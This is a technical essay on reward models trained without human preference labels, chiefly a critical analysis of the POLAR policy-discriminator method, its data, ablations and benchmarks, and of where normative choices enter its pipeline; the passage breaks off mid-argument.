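# Where the values come from in reward models pre-trained without human preferences

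## Reward models and what "without human preferences" means

A reward model is a program that gives a language model's answers numerical scores. Developers use the scores in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the language model writes answers and becomes more likely to write ones like those that scored well. The standards behind the scores usually come from people. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they would pick.

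Some developers now begin training reward models on comparisons that no person judged. A program builds the pairs, for instance by checking whether the same language model wrote both answers. Human judgement comes in later or, according to some papers' titles, not at all. The finished model still ranks some answers above others, but the source of that ranking is less obvious than when annotators judge the comparisons. The phrase "without human preferences" does little to clarify it, because researchers use the phrase to mean several different things.

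### The usual route

Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole answer, so a policy is a language model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt, written π(y | x) for answer y and prompt x. The same model before and after fine-tuning counts as two policies.

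A language model pre-trained only on web text makes a poor assistant. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and responds with more questions, about Germany and Italy. Around the time of ChatGPT, the usual remedy had three steps, and OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. Developers first fine-tuned the model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, most of them written by people. They then sampled several answers to each of a large set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), had people compare them, and trained a reward model on the choices. Finally, the fine-tuned model, called the policy, answered prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scored the answers, and an optimiser adjusted the policy to produce higher-scoring ones.

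Training recipes have become more complex since then. Leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and several developers finish by merging specialist models into one. Reward models still matter for tasks where no program can check the answer.

A reward model is usually a pre-trained language model, called the *backbone*, with a small extra layer on top that turns the backbone's last internal state into one number.

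### What the comparisons fix

The standard way to learn scores from pairs rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the *Bradley–Terry loss*, which for a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is

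$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model's predicted probability that A wins is σ(1.5), about 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if A is the labeled winner and 1.70 if B is. In the second case, the next training step raises B's score relative to A's.

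Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5 and the loss unchanged. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by noting that the loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels. If an answer to the wine question scores 2.0 and an answer to a tax question scores 3.0, we therefore can't tell from the scores which answer is better, and a high score by itself does not mean that an answer is good.

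The formula doesn't refer to a person, either. Annotators can label the winning answer in the data, but so can another language model or a rule such as "the answer from the bigger model wins". The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so a reward model can be trained without annotators.

### From a score to a new policy, and back

In the reinforcement-learning step, developers don't simply maximise the score. They start from a policy π₀, normally the fine-tuned model, and charge the new policy for moving away from it:

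$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are the same. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, even where moving away would raise the reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

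This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the starting policy by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one.

If the wine question had only the two answers above, and the starting policy wrote A 20% of the time and B 80%, then with β = 1, A's weight would be 0.2 × e^2.0 = 1.48 and B's would be 0.8 × e^0.5 = 1.32, so the new policy would write A 53% of the time. With β = 0.5 it would write A 83% of the time, and with β = 5, 25%. Adding 100 to both scores would multiply both weights by the same factor, which the rescaling would cancel. So the constant that the comparisons leave undetermined has no effect at this stage either, which Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma. Nobody computes the formula directly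 for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. The optimiser instead approximates the policy that the formula defines.

Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is one of the constants that make no difference. The remaining term is the log of a *density ratio*, which is how much more probable the answer is under one policy than under the other. In the example with β = 1, the log ratios are 0.97 for A and −0.53 for B. They differ by 1.5, as do the scores that produced them.

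The formula also works without a reward model. The log of the ratio between any two policies is a reward function, provided that the policy in the denominator gives some probability to everything the other one writes. Ideal training from the denominator policy on that reward (with the same β) ends at the numerator policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove a converse: under mild assumptions, every reward function that Bradley–Terry comparisons can express has an equivalent of this form. They used the result to drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. On-policy distillation, a more recent use that Lambert describes as a core method by 2026, involves no comparisons. A student model writes an answer, and the training signal for each word-piece is its log-probability under a teacher model minus its log-probability under the student, so the developer determines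 what counts as better by choosing the teacher.

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) base their reward model, POLAR, on the same identity. They first train it to recognise whether the same policy wrote two answers.

The identity turns any pair of policies into a reward, but it doesn't show whether that reward is worth having. If we fine-tune a model to insult its users, the log ratio of its probabilities to the original model's is a valid reward function for insults. Swapping the two policies reverses the sign of every score.

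### Three claims behind one phrase

The appeal of doing without annotators is partly money. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for a language model's verdict. Dou and colleagues add that annotators' standards differ and that models trained on their choices often generalise poorly. So there are many methods that avoid human comparisons, and a paper that advertises this could be making any of three claims:

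- **No human labels.** No person judged which answer in a training pair was better.
- **No preference-trained sources.** None of the models that wrote or labelled the training data had itself learned from human preferences.
- **No human judgement anywhere.** People's views of what is good also played no part in choosing the data, the starting weights, the settings or the benchmarks.

In practice, a method can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model decides which of two answers better fits a written principle. Those pairs have no human labels, but people wrote the principles. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that a model supplied only the harmlessness labels in the original system, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. If the judging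 model is an ordinary chat assistant, its verdicts also reflect the preferences of earlier annotators. The same is true of the answers when chat assistants write them. A program can check that two answers came from different chat models without judging their quality, but the answers may differ partly because each company's annotators liked different things.

Human preferences can also enter a reward model through its starting weights. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports on two reward models for generated video, both trained on pairs that an automatic procedure built and labelled. One started from a general vision-language model with no earlier reward training. The other started from VideoReward, a reward model already trained on human preferences, so it still depended on human labels even though its new pairs did not. The model trained without any human labels beat VideoReward by 60.1 to 56.3 on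 one benchmark and lost to it on three others by 1.7 to 5.2 points. Knowing only which of two generators made each clip is enough to predict 74% to 78% of the human labels in the preference benchmarks, so a reward model can do well on them by recognising the generator.

Human judgement can also enter through a model's settings, where it is easier to overlook. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and Brantley (2026) train a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to score a caption from the web above an altered version of it. They train without preference labels, but they use labelled data to choose which internal layer of the frozen model the scorer reads, which introduces a small human judgement about the result. A benchmark is also a weak guide to what such a model rewards. Two scorers they trained on separate halves of the altered captions tied on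 the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

Reward models trained without human labels can still be tested against human judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models (2026)* elicited moral labels for 4,000 examples from a language model, trained a reward model on them, used it to label the remaining data, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model agreed with NormBank, a collection of human judgements about social norms, 71% to 75% of the time, close to the accuracy of a version with human labels. POLAR relies more on human judgements, since Dou and colleagues fine-tune it on human rankings after pre-training and then test it on human preferences.

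The methods covered here use no human labels in pre-training. Each one has to be checked for whether its sources were preference-trained and where else human judgement came in. A useful method is unlikely to satisfy the strictest claim, that no human judgement was involved at all, because someone has to decide that the method is useful.

### Direction and weighting

A reward model's *normative content* is whatever makes it rank one answer above another. It has two parts. *Direction* is which side of a difference gets the higher score, and *weighting* is how much each kind of difference counts. For example, one flat is 20 minutes from work and has 40 square metres, while another is 45 minutes away and has 60. A surveyor can report both differences exactly and still have no opinion about which flat to take. Choosing requires direction, such as preferring a shorter commute and more space, but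 two tenants who share those preferences can still choose differently because they weight them differently. A tenant who counts a minute and a square metre equally takes the near flat, by 25 points to 20, while one who counts each square metre double takes the far one, by 40 to 25.

Human comparisons show the direction of raters' preferences fairly directly, but show their relative weights only in aggregate. In Zhao's medical example, the rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. The label records which answer won but not how much the rater valued caution or brevity, so the reward model has to infer that from many other pairs.

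With a density ratio, both parts come from the two policies. Suppose that policy P uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and is correct in 60%, while policy Q uses them in 20% and is correct in 50%. Assume too that format and correctness are independent and that the policies are otherwise alike. With β = 1, the reward for each kind of answer is:

| Kind of answer | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Reward, log(P/Q) |
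| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, bullet points | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| Wrong, bullet points | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Correct, plain prose | 0.12 | 0.40 | −1.20 |
| Wrong, plain prose | 0.08 | 0.40 | −1.61 |

A correct answer outscores a wrong one in the same format, as most people would want. But bullet points add 2.77 to the score and correctness adds only 0.41, so a wrong answer with bullet points beats a correct one in prose. Changing β would scale all four numbers together without changing their order. To make correctness count for more than format, a developer would need two policies that differ more in how often they are right than in how they format their answers.

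## Training a reward model to recognise which policy wrote an answer

A developer who uses the log ratio of two policies as a reward has to choose both policies first. POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning) postpones that choice. Dou and colleagues train a reward model that takes a prompt, a *reference answer* and a candidate answer, and scores the candidate higher if it seems to come from the policy that wrote the reference. Whoever later runs reinforcement learning supplies the references, and the policy in training earns reward for answers that resemble them.

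Earlier researchers had also turned discriminators into rewards. In Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (2016), a discriminator learns to tell a policy's behaviour from that of an expert someone has already chosen. POLAR's pre-training has no expert. Dou and colleagues call it "criterion-agnostic" and argue that this is an advantage because a criterion for ranking answers often has an opposite that reverses the ranking. In their view, nobody could train a model on every criterion, so a general model should start out committed to none. By their account, then, pre-training doesn't determine which answers should rank higher, and the human rankings and reference answers that come later have to do so.

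### Pre-training: who wrote this?

A program takes a text from an ordinary pre-training corpus and keeps an opening of 1 to 1,024 tokens (word-pieces). It then draws two policies at random from a pool of language models. The first policy continues the opening twice and the second continues it once. One of the first policy's continuations serves as the reference, and the other two continuations are the candidates. The only label, called a *same-policy label*, records which candidate came from the same policy as the reference.

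The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reference as an extra input:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,A_1,A_2) - r(x,A_1,B_1)\big)$$

Here x is the opening, A₁ the reference, A₂ the first policy's other continuation and B₁ the second policy's continuation. Suppose the opening is the first half of a recipe for lentil soup. Policy A finishes it twice in numbered steps, and policy B finishes it once in a chatty paragraph. If the reward model scores A's second ending at 1.2 and B's at 0.4, the loss is 0.37, against 0.69 for a model that scores them equally. The correct choice is the ending from the same policy as the reference, regardless of which recipe is better. If B had written two endings and A one, the correct choice would have been a chatty ending.

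The pool has 184 policies:

- 53 open base models, which have learned only to continue text, from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, ChatGLM, DeepSeek, Gemma and InternLM families
- 53 open chat models from the same families
- 78 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of a single base model, InternLM3-8B

The policies wrote 3.60 trillion tokens in total. The base models and checkpoints, which had no chat training, wrote 3.56 trillion of these, or about 99%. The chat models wrote the other 0.04 trillion in response to a small set of human instructions. Pre-training uses no human labels. The pool is less varied than its size suggests. If the program draws base policies with equal probability, about 35% of comparisons are between two snapshots of the same InternLM3 model, so the reward model has to distinguish an earlier stage of one training run from a later one.

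Several smaller decisions affect which differences the reward model can learn. The developers sampled from the policies at temperature 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. They drew each token from the 50 most likely, or from fewer if those already covered 90% of the probability. Dou and colleagues found that a lower temperature gave too little contrast between policies, while a higher one distorted their characteristic behaviour. Some models also got stuck repeating text. The developers shortened these passages but deliberately left some of the repetition, which a human grader would have penalised, because it helps identify which policy wrote the text.

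The reward model started from InternLM2.5, a language model pre-trained by the same laboratory. The 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2.5 had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. POLAR-7B then trained on the 3.6 trillion tokens of policy text for 175 hours on 912 Nvidia H800 chips. A smaller version, POLAR-1.8B, trained on 0.94 trillion tokens.

Dou and colleagues also trained five reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters. The loss on held-out comparisons fell smoothly as size increased, in proportion to N^−0.0425 for N parameters, so doubling the size cuts the loss by about 3%. This scaling law is for recognising which policy wrote an answer, and it would apply to judging quality only if the two skills improve together.

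### Fine-tuning: which answer did the staff prefer?

Human judgement enters at the next stage. In the conference slides, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, describe pre-training as needing "no manual labels" and fine-tuning as the step that aligns the model with human comparisons. The fine-tuning data has 150,000 prompts with three answers each, which company staff ranked by preference and by how well they followed the instructions. For a ranking A, B, C from best to worst, the loss is

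$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,A,B) - r(x,A,C)\big)$$

The formula has the same form as before, but B now counts as closer to A because a person preferred B to C, regardless of which policy wrote B.

The paper gives two accounts of where the three answers came from. In the main text, Dou and colleagues write that a single policy produced all three, and that the human ranking lets them treat the answers as if different policies had written them. According to the appendix, most prompts came from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which already had two answers per prompt. The developers added a third from a model chosen at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. For a small share of prompts from real users, all three answers came from those four models or from the pool. The appendix is much more specific, so its account is probably the accurate one.

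The reward model can't predict the ranking from authorship if one policy wrote all three answers. But if a much stronger assistant wrote one of them, staff probably ranked that answer first fairly often, which made it the reference. During fine-tuning, the model could then partly learn that answers in the style of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 are better. Dou and colleagues don't report how often each source came first, so the size of this effect is unknown.

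The appendix also calls the second- and third-ranked answers the negative pair, whereas the formula pairs the first with the third. The data format in the developers' model card, *POLAR 7B Base*, fits the formula because it has one reference, one chosen answer and one rejected answer.

Fine-tuning POLAR-7B took 8 chip-hours (half an hour on 16 chips), about 1/20,000 of the roughly 160,000 used for pre-training. The developers tried several settings and kept one that avoided over-optimisation, which usually means that a score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. To choose on that basis, they needed a way to judge the results other than that score.

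### Reinforcement learning: how close is this to the reference?

For reinforcement learning, the developers collected 1.25 million prompts and had GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, again chosen at random, write a reference answer to each. No annotators took part, though these assistants reflect their makers' preferences. The policy being trained answers the same prompt, POLAR scores that answer by comparing it with the reference, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, updates the policy.

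Dou and colleagues trained four chat models in this way and compared POLAR with five other reward models. The strongest rival in every case was WorldPM-72B, a reward model with 72 billion parameters. The figures are averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
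| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR-7B beats a model ten times its size in every row, but its gains are uneven. Three of the 20 benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, account for 47% to 62% of its improvement, depending on the policy. On all three, a language model judges open-ended answers. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 23.73 to 72.30, while its score fell from 71.34 to 70.73 on HumanEval, a coding test, and from 60.73 to 50.73 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. AlignBench and MT-Bench use a ten-point scale, so even a large improvement on them barely changes the average score.

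Dou and colleagues tested whether the reference answers alone could account for the gains by training three of the policies to imitate them directly, with no reward model. The averages were 56.44 for InternLM3, 54.66 for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.82 for Qwen2.5-32B, so the first two ended slightly below where they started and the third gained 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning with POLAR clearly produced better results from the same references.

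Imitation reproduced part of the gain. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's AlpacaEval score from 37.27 to 75.53, close to the 78.88 the model reached with POLAR, but it left the two smaller policies well below their starting scores on WildBench. Since both methods aim at the same answers, the comparison shows that POLAR is an effective way to move a policy towards a target, but not that POLAR adds a standard of quality beyond that target. The paper doesn't include a run of reinforcement learning with a simple similarity score in place of POLAR, which would have been a more telling control.

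Later users seem to treat POLAR in the same way. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, uses a POLAR score as one of several rewards and describes it as reflecting "semantic alignment with reference outputs". It rewards formatting, tool use and citations separately. The policies learned the formatting rules within about 100 training steps, while the POLAR score was still rising after 800.

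### What each ingredient adds

Dou and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. They trained a traditional reward model on the 150,000 human-ranked examples, without references or policy pre-training. A second model used the same examples with references, and the full POLAR added the pre-training. All three reward models started from InternLM2.5. The policy in the reinforcement-learning runs was InternLM3-8B, which averaged 56.49 before that training.

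| Reward model | RL average, 1.8B | RL average, 7B | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rankings only | 57.60 | 59.73 | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| With references | 59.45 | 60.76 | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| With references and pre-training | 62.60 | 63.18 | 74.0% | 76.3% |

For the 7B model, the policy gains 6.7 points in total: 3.2 from a traditional reward model, 1.0 from adding references and 2.4 from adding pre-training. Pre-training helps the 1.8B model more, contributing about half of its gain. At 7B, nearly two-thirds of the gain from pre-training again comes from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench.

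The results are quite different for preference accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. References raise it by 9.3 points at 1.8B parameters and 5.7 at 7B. Pre-training raises it by 1.4 points at 1.8B and lowers it by 0.2 at 7B.

In their abstract, Dou and colleagues report that POLAR-7B reaches 81.0% preference accuracy on science and technology questions and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 54.8% and 57.9% for the best existing reward models. The 7B version without pre-training scored 77.4% and 86.8%. Most of the first improvement and all of the second therefore came from the references and the fine-tuning data. Dou and colleagues conclude from the mismatch between preference accuracy and reinforcement learning results that preference tests are a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be in reinforcement learning. They may well be right,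 but then the preference results are also weak evidence that the pre-training helps.

### What 66.3% measures

POLAR-1.8B with pre-training only is the ablation most relevant to where the values come from. It was trained on 0.94 trillion tokens of policy text and no human rankings. It averages 66.3% on the preference test, where guessing would give 50%, but the test's design rules out the conclusion that learning to tell authors apart taught the model something about quality.

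The main test uses RMB, a benchmark from an overlapping group at Fudan University. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it by having 14 language models answer prompts taken mostly from real conversations. Given published descriptions of helpfulness or harmlessness, GPT-4 listed five features that an answer to each prompt should have, then scored each answer on a five-point scale. Three annotators also compared a sample of answer pairs, and their choices matched GPT-4's 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. The benchmark therefore mostly tests prediction of GPT-4's scores, which POLAR's developers call human preference prediction. POLAR's developers also built a second test set from user queries, for which people ranked the answers.

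In both sets, Dou and colleagues give the reward model the top-ranked answer as its reference and have it choose between the second- and third-ranked answers, so it never has to find the best answer itself. Suppose the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, and the best answer is "November 1989", the next is "1989" and the worst is "1991". A program that only compares texts would tend to rate "1989" as closer to the reference than "1991", even if it encoded no historical facts and no preference for accuracy.

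Dou and colleagues tested almost exactly that. They used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers, and chose whichever candidate's list was closer to the reference's. This method averaged 65.5%, which differs from pre-trained POLAR's average by 0.8 points, or about one standard error if each average rests on roughly 3,000 questions. On this test, pre-training alone did about as well as an off-the-shelf measure of similarity.

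Fine-tuning then raised POLAR to 74.0%, compared with 72.6% for fine-tuning without the pre-training. The developers acknowledge that the pre-trained model on its own "fails to achieve meaningful performance in preference prediction", and compare it to a language model that knows a great deal but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions.

Reasoning questions seem to be an exception, since fine-tuning lowered the pre-trained model's score on them from 92.3% to 69.2%. But nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one thirteenth, so it probably has about 13 questions, and the drop would be from 12 right answers to 9.

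A fairer test of whether pre-training supplies a preference would give the model the *worst* of three answers as its reference and ask it to choose between the other two. A model that had learned to judge quality should still pick the better one, while a model that only measured similarity to the reference would tend to pick the worse one. Dou and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

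Individual scores give a closer view of what the finished model rewards. Dou and colleagues published several for the question of how many r's there are in "strawberry", which language models were once notorious for getting wrong. Their reference was the single sentence "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." In *POLAR 7B Base* the developers repeated the exercise with a longer reference that also spells out the word letter by letter. Both sets of scores come from the fine-tuned POLAR-7B. Six kinds of answer appear in both, with trivial differences in wording:

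| Candidate answer | Score with short reference | Score with long reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, answers 3 | 0.69 | −6.71 |
| Spells out the word, counts 3, answers 3 | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, answers 3 | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| Spells out the word, counts 3, answers 2 | −9.56 | −7.13 |
| Spells out the word, counts 2, answers 2 | −10.94 | −8.47 |
| Short, answers 2 | −9.52 | −10.82 |

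In both columns, every answer of 3 scores higher than every answer of 2. The developers wanted to show this, and it counts in POLAR's favour, but the margins are thin. The smallest gap between an answer of 3 and an answer of 2 is 0.23 points with the short reference and 0.03 with the long one.

Two fully correct answers can get very different scores. With the short reference, the short correct answer scores 7.2 points higher than the spelled-out one. Part of that gap arises because the short answer is identical to the reference. But a rewording, "The word 'strawberry' contains 3 'r's", still scores −1.34, which is 5.1 points above the spelled-out answer. With the long reference, the spelled-out answer scores 4.7 points higher than the short one.

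The correct answer scores higher in both columns, but showing one's work raises the score when the reference is long and lowers it when the reference is short. The weight on correctness also changes. Answering 2 instead of 3 in the short sentence lowers the score by 10.2 points when the reference is short and by 4.1 when it is long. A policy trained against terse references would therefore tend to become terse, whether or not users want to see the working. Because both references give the right number, the example doesn't show whether POLAR would reward "2" if the reference had said 2.

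POLAR does more than match words, at least after fine-tuning. In a second example, the prompt asks for one short, witty sentence that sums up the first *Dune* novel. A near-copy of the reference that replaces the spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scores −7.71, below a differently worded but accurate joke at −6.92. A simple measure of word overlap would probably have reversed their order. The near-copy still scores higher than an accurate summary that isn't funny (−8.65) and a funny one that is too long (−8.43), despite its wrong plot. Dou and colleagues also mention early experiments in which POLAR still scored correct answers higher when the reference came from a *different* prompt with a similar line of reasoning. They give no figures, but if the finding holds up, POLAR can use a reference as a guide to the kind of answer wanted as well as a text to match.

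### Does POLAR need far fewer labels?

Dou and colleagues argue that pre-training sharply cuts annotation costs. In an appendix table, they compare POLAR's 150,000 labelled examples with about 15.1 million for WorldPM-72B and about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, a reward model from Skywork AI. However, they describe Skywork's training data in the same appendix as 80,000 preference pairs.

The smaller figure is correct for the model they tested. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 pairs. People labelled 13,930 of them, GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the remaining 59,539. POLAR thus used almost twice as many labelled examples as Skywork-Reward-8B, and nearly eleven times as many with human labels.

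The 40 million figure probably comes from a successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Even there, annotators took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, and software filtered and relabelled the rest.

The comparison with WorldPM is sounder, since its developers did start with 15 million pairs. But those pairs came from public forums and weren't commissioned like the labels POLAR's staff produced, so the saving in annotation costs is smaller than the ratio of 100 to 1 implies. Cost comparisons should also include the 1.25 million reference answers, which required four leading models but no annotators.

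The ablations allow a cleaner comparison because they hold the 150,000 labels fixed. Pre-training improved the reinforcement-learning average by 2.4 to 3.2 points, which supports the narrower claim that pre-training improves the results from a given set of labels.

### Where someone made a choice

People ranked answers for training at only one stage of POLAR's pipeline. But someone made a decision that could affect which answers score well at each of these points:

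1. The source of the openings: an ordinary pre-training corpus, plus a small share of human instructions.
2. The policy pool. The developers picked models from December 2023 onwards for variety in training data and in answers, then added 78 snapshots of one model.
3. The mix of authors, with about 99% of the text from base models and 1% from chat models.
4. The sampling settings, the length limit and the decision to keep traces of looping.
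5. The rule that a shared author raises the score. With the sign reversed, POLAR would reward distance from the reference.
6. The backbone, InternLM2.5.
7. The fine-tuning prompts, mostly from two public preference datasets.
8. The models whose answers the staff ranked.
9. The choice of company staff as judges, and of preference and instruction-following as their standard.
10. The use of the top-ranked answer as the reference, so that the loss compares only the other two.
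11. The fine-tuning settings, which the developers selected after trying several.
12. The 1.25 million prompts for reinforcement learning, which determine the situations in which the policy gets any feedback.
13. The four assistants that wrote the reference answers, and the random draw among them. A developer who wanted shorter answers or more refusals could change the references and leave the reward model alone.
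14. The starting policies and the reinforcement-learning settings, including how strongly to penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point.
15. The tests: 20 benchmarks with equal weight in the average, and a preference test that relies largely on GPT-4's scores.

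## What same-policy labels can and cannot teach

Dou and colleagues are only partly right that POLAR's pre-training commits the reward model to no standard of quality. Same-policy labels carry no information about which of two policies is better, but they do affect how much weight the model gives to each kind of difference between policies. The model learns to reward whatever distinguishes the policy that wrote the reference from the others in the pool, so choosing a pool also means choosing those weights.

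### The case for a neutral objective

Dou and colleagues argue that pre-training should not presuppose any criterion, because criteria often have opposites and nobody could train on them all. They say that recognising which policy wrote a text meets this condition, because a developer can later choose any policy as the target.

The claim about reversals is true, and "often" is too cautious. Putting a minus sign in front of any score reverses its ranking.

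A reward model doesn't need to start out neutral. Developers who train on human rankings pick one criterion and accept that the model will be no use to people who want the opposite. This is a drawback for criteria such as length, since some users want short answers and others want long ones. But hardly anyone wants wrong answers to factual questions, so there is little benefit in a reward model that is as likely to reward wrong answers as correct ones.

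The argument also doesn't account for weighting. The tenant who counts each square metre double when comparing flats has an exact opposite, who wants a smaller flat and a longer commute but still counts each square metre double. A training method could therefore treat every criterion and its opposite equally and still make floor space count twice as much as commuting time. The existence of reversals is at most a reason to be neutral about direction, such as whether a larger or smaller flat is better.

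### Why the labels contain no direction

Suppose policy A fills its medical answers with caveats and policy B is blunt. Ann prefers A's answers and Ben prefers B's. Both run POLAR's labelling program on the same texts. The program labels texts only by which policy wrote them, so Ann and Ben get identical files, and if they train on them in the same way, they get identical reward models. That model can't match both of their preferences. If it scores one policy higher, the reason must be something other than the labels, such as its starting weights.

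If policy B had written all of policy A's answers and A all of B's, a rule that ranks A above B would rank the texts in the opposite order. The same-policy labels would not change, because two answers written by the same policy would still share an author.

Research on learning from pairs reached a similar result years before POLAR. In *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data*, Bao, Niu and Sugiyama (2018) wanted to train classifiers on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics, where people may not want to state their own beliefs but may be willing to say whose beliefs they share. They show that pairs from the same class, plus unlabeled examples, are enough to separate two classes. To tell which class is the positive one, they also need to know at least which class is larger. Shimada, Bao and colleagues (2019) extended the method to pairs from different classes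 in *Classification from Pairwise Similarities/Dissimilarities and Unlabeled Data via Empirical Risk Minimization*. This is closer to POLAR, where each training example has one candidate from the same policy as the reference and one from a different policy.

A follow-up, *Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2020), makes the relation exact. Suppose a classifier puts 10% of examples in the wrong class. It misjudges whether two examples match when it gets exactly one of them wrong, which happens for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. A classifier that gets 90% of examples wrong also misjudges 18% of pairs. In general,

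$$R_{\text{clus}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sqrt{1-2R_{\text{pair}}}}{2}$$

where $R_{\text{pair}}$ is the share of pairs that the classifier misjudges. $R_{\text{clus}}$ is its error rate on single examples, or its error rate after we swap the names of the two classes, whichever is lower. For 18% of pairs the formula gives 10%. Pairs can thus teach a classifier exactly where the boundary lies without any hint of which side is which. If the two classes are equally large, the paper calls it "hopeless" to find that out from pairs alone. If they aren't, someone could break the tie by declaring the larger class to be the good one, but for POLAR that would mean judging that most of the pool's answers are good.

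Knowing more about how the policies behave may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want. They model a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A woman who drives to the coast every Sunday may like the coast and plan well, or she may hate it and plan so perversely that she always gets what she hates.

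Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, for instance that the woman has no preferences and her planner outputs her actions regardless. They argue that choosing sensibly requires "normative assumptions", which we can't get from observation.

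POLAR doesn't try to infer what its policies want, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But its rule that a response scores higher if it comes from the same policy as the reference is a normative assumption in much the same sense. The rule assumes that the reference's policy is worth copying, and no amount of text from the policies could show that the opposite rule is wrong. Human rankings also depend on an assumption, that annotators put the better answer first, but most people would accept it.

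### From the reinforcement-learning objective to the loss

Dou and colleagues present their pre-training as a consequence of the standard reinforcement-learning objective. The first part of their argument uses standard algebra to show that the reward equals β log(π\*/π_init) plus a constant, where π\* is the ideal policy for some task and π_init is the policy at the start of training. Without the constant, the average reward over answers from π\* is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

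They then point out that the divergence is zero when the policies match. "Motivated by this observation", they train a model to judge how far apart two policies are from one answer by each. This step is an analogy, and several things change along the way:

- **The inputs.** The derived reward depends on one answer and two known policies. The trained model gets two answers and has to infer the policies from the text.
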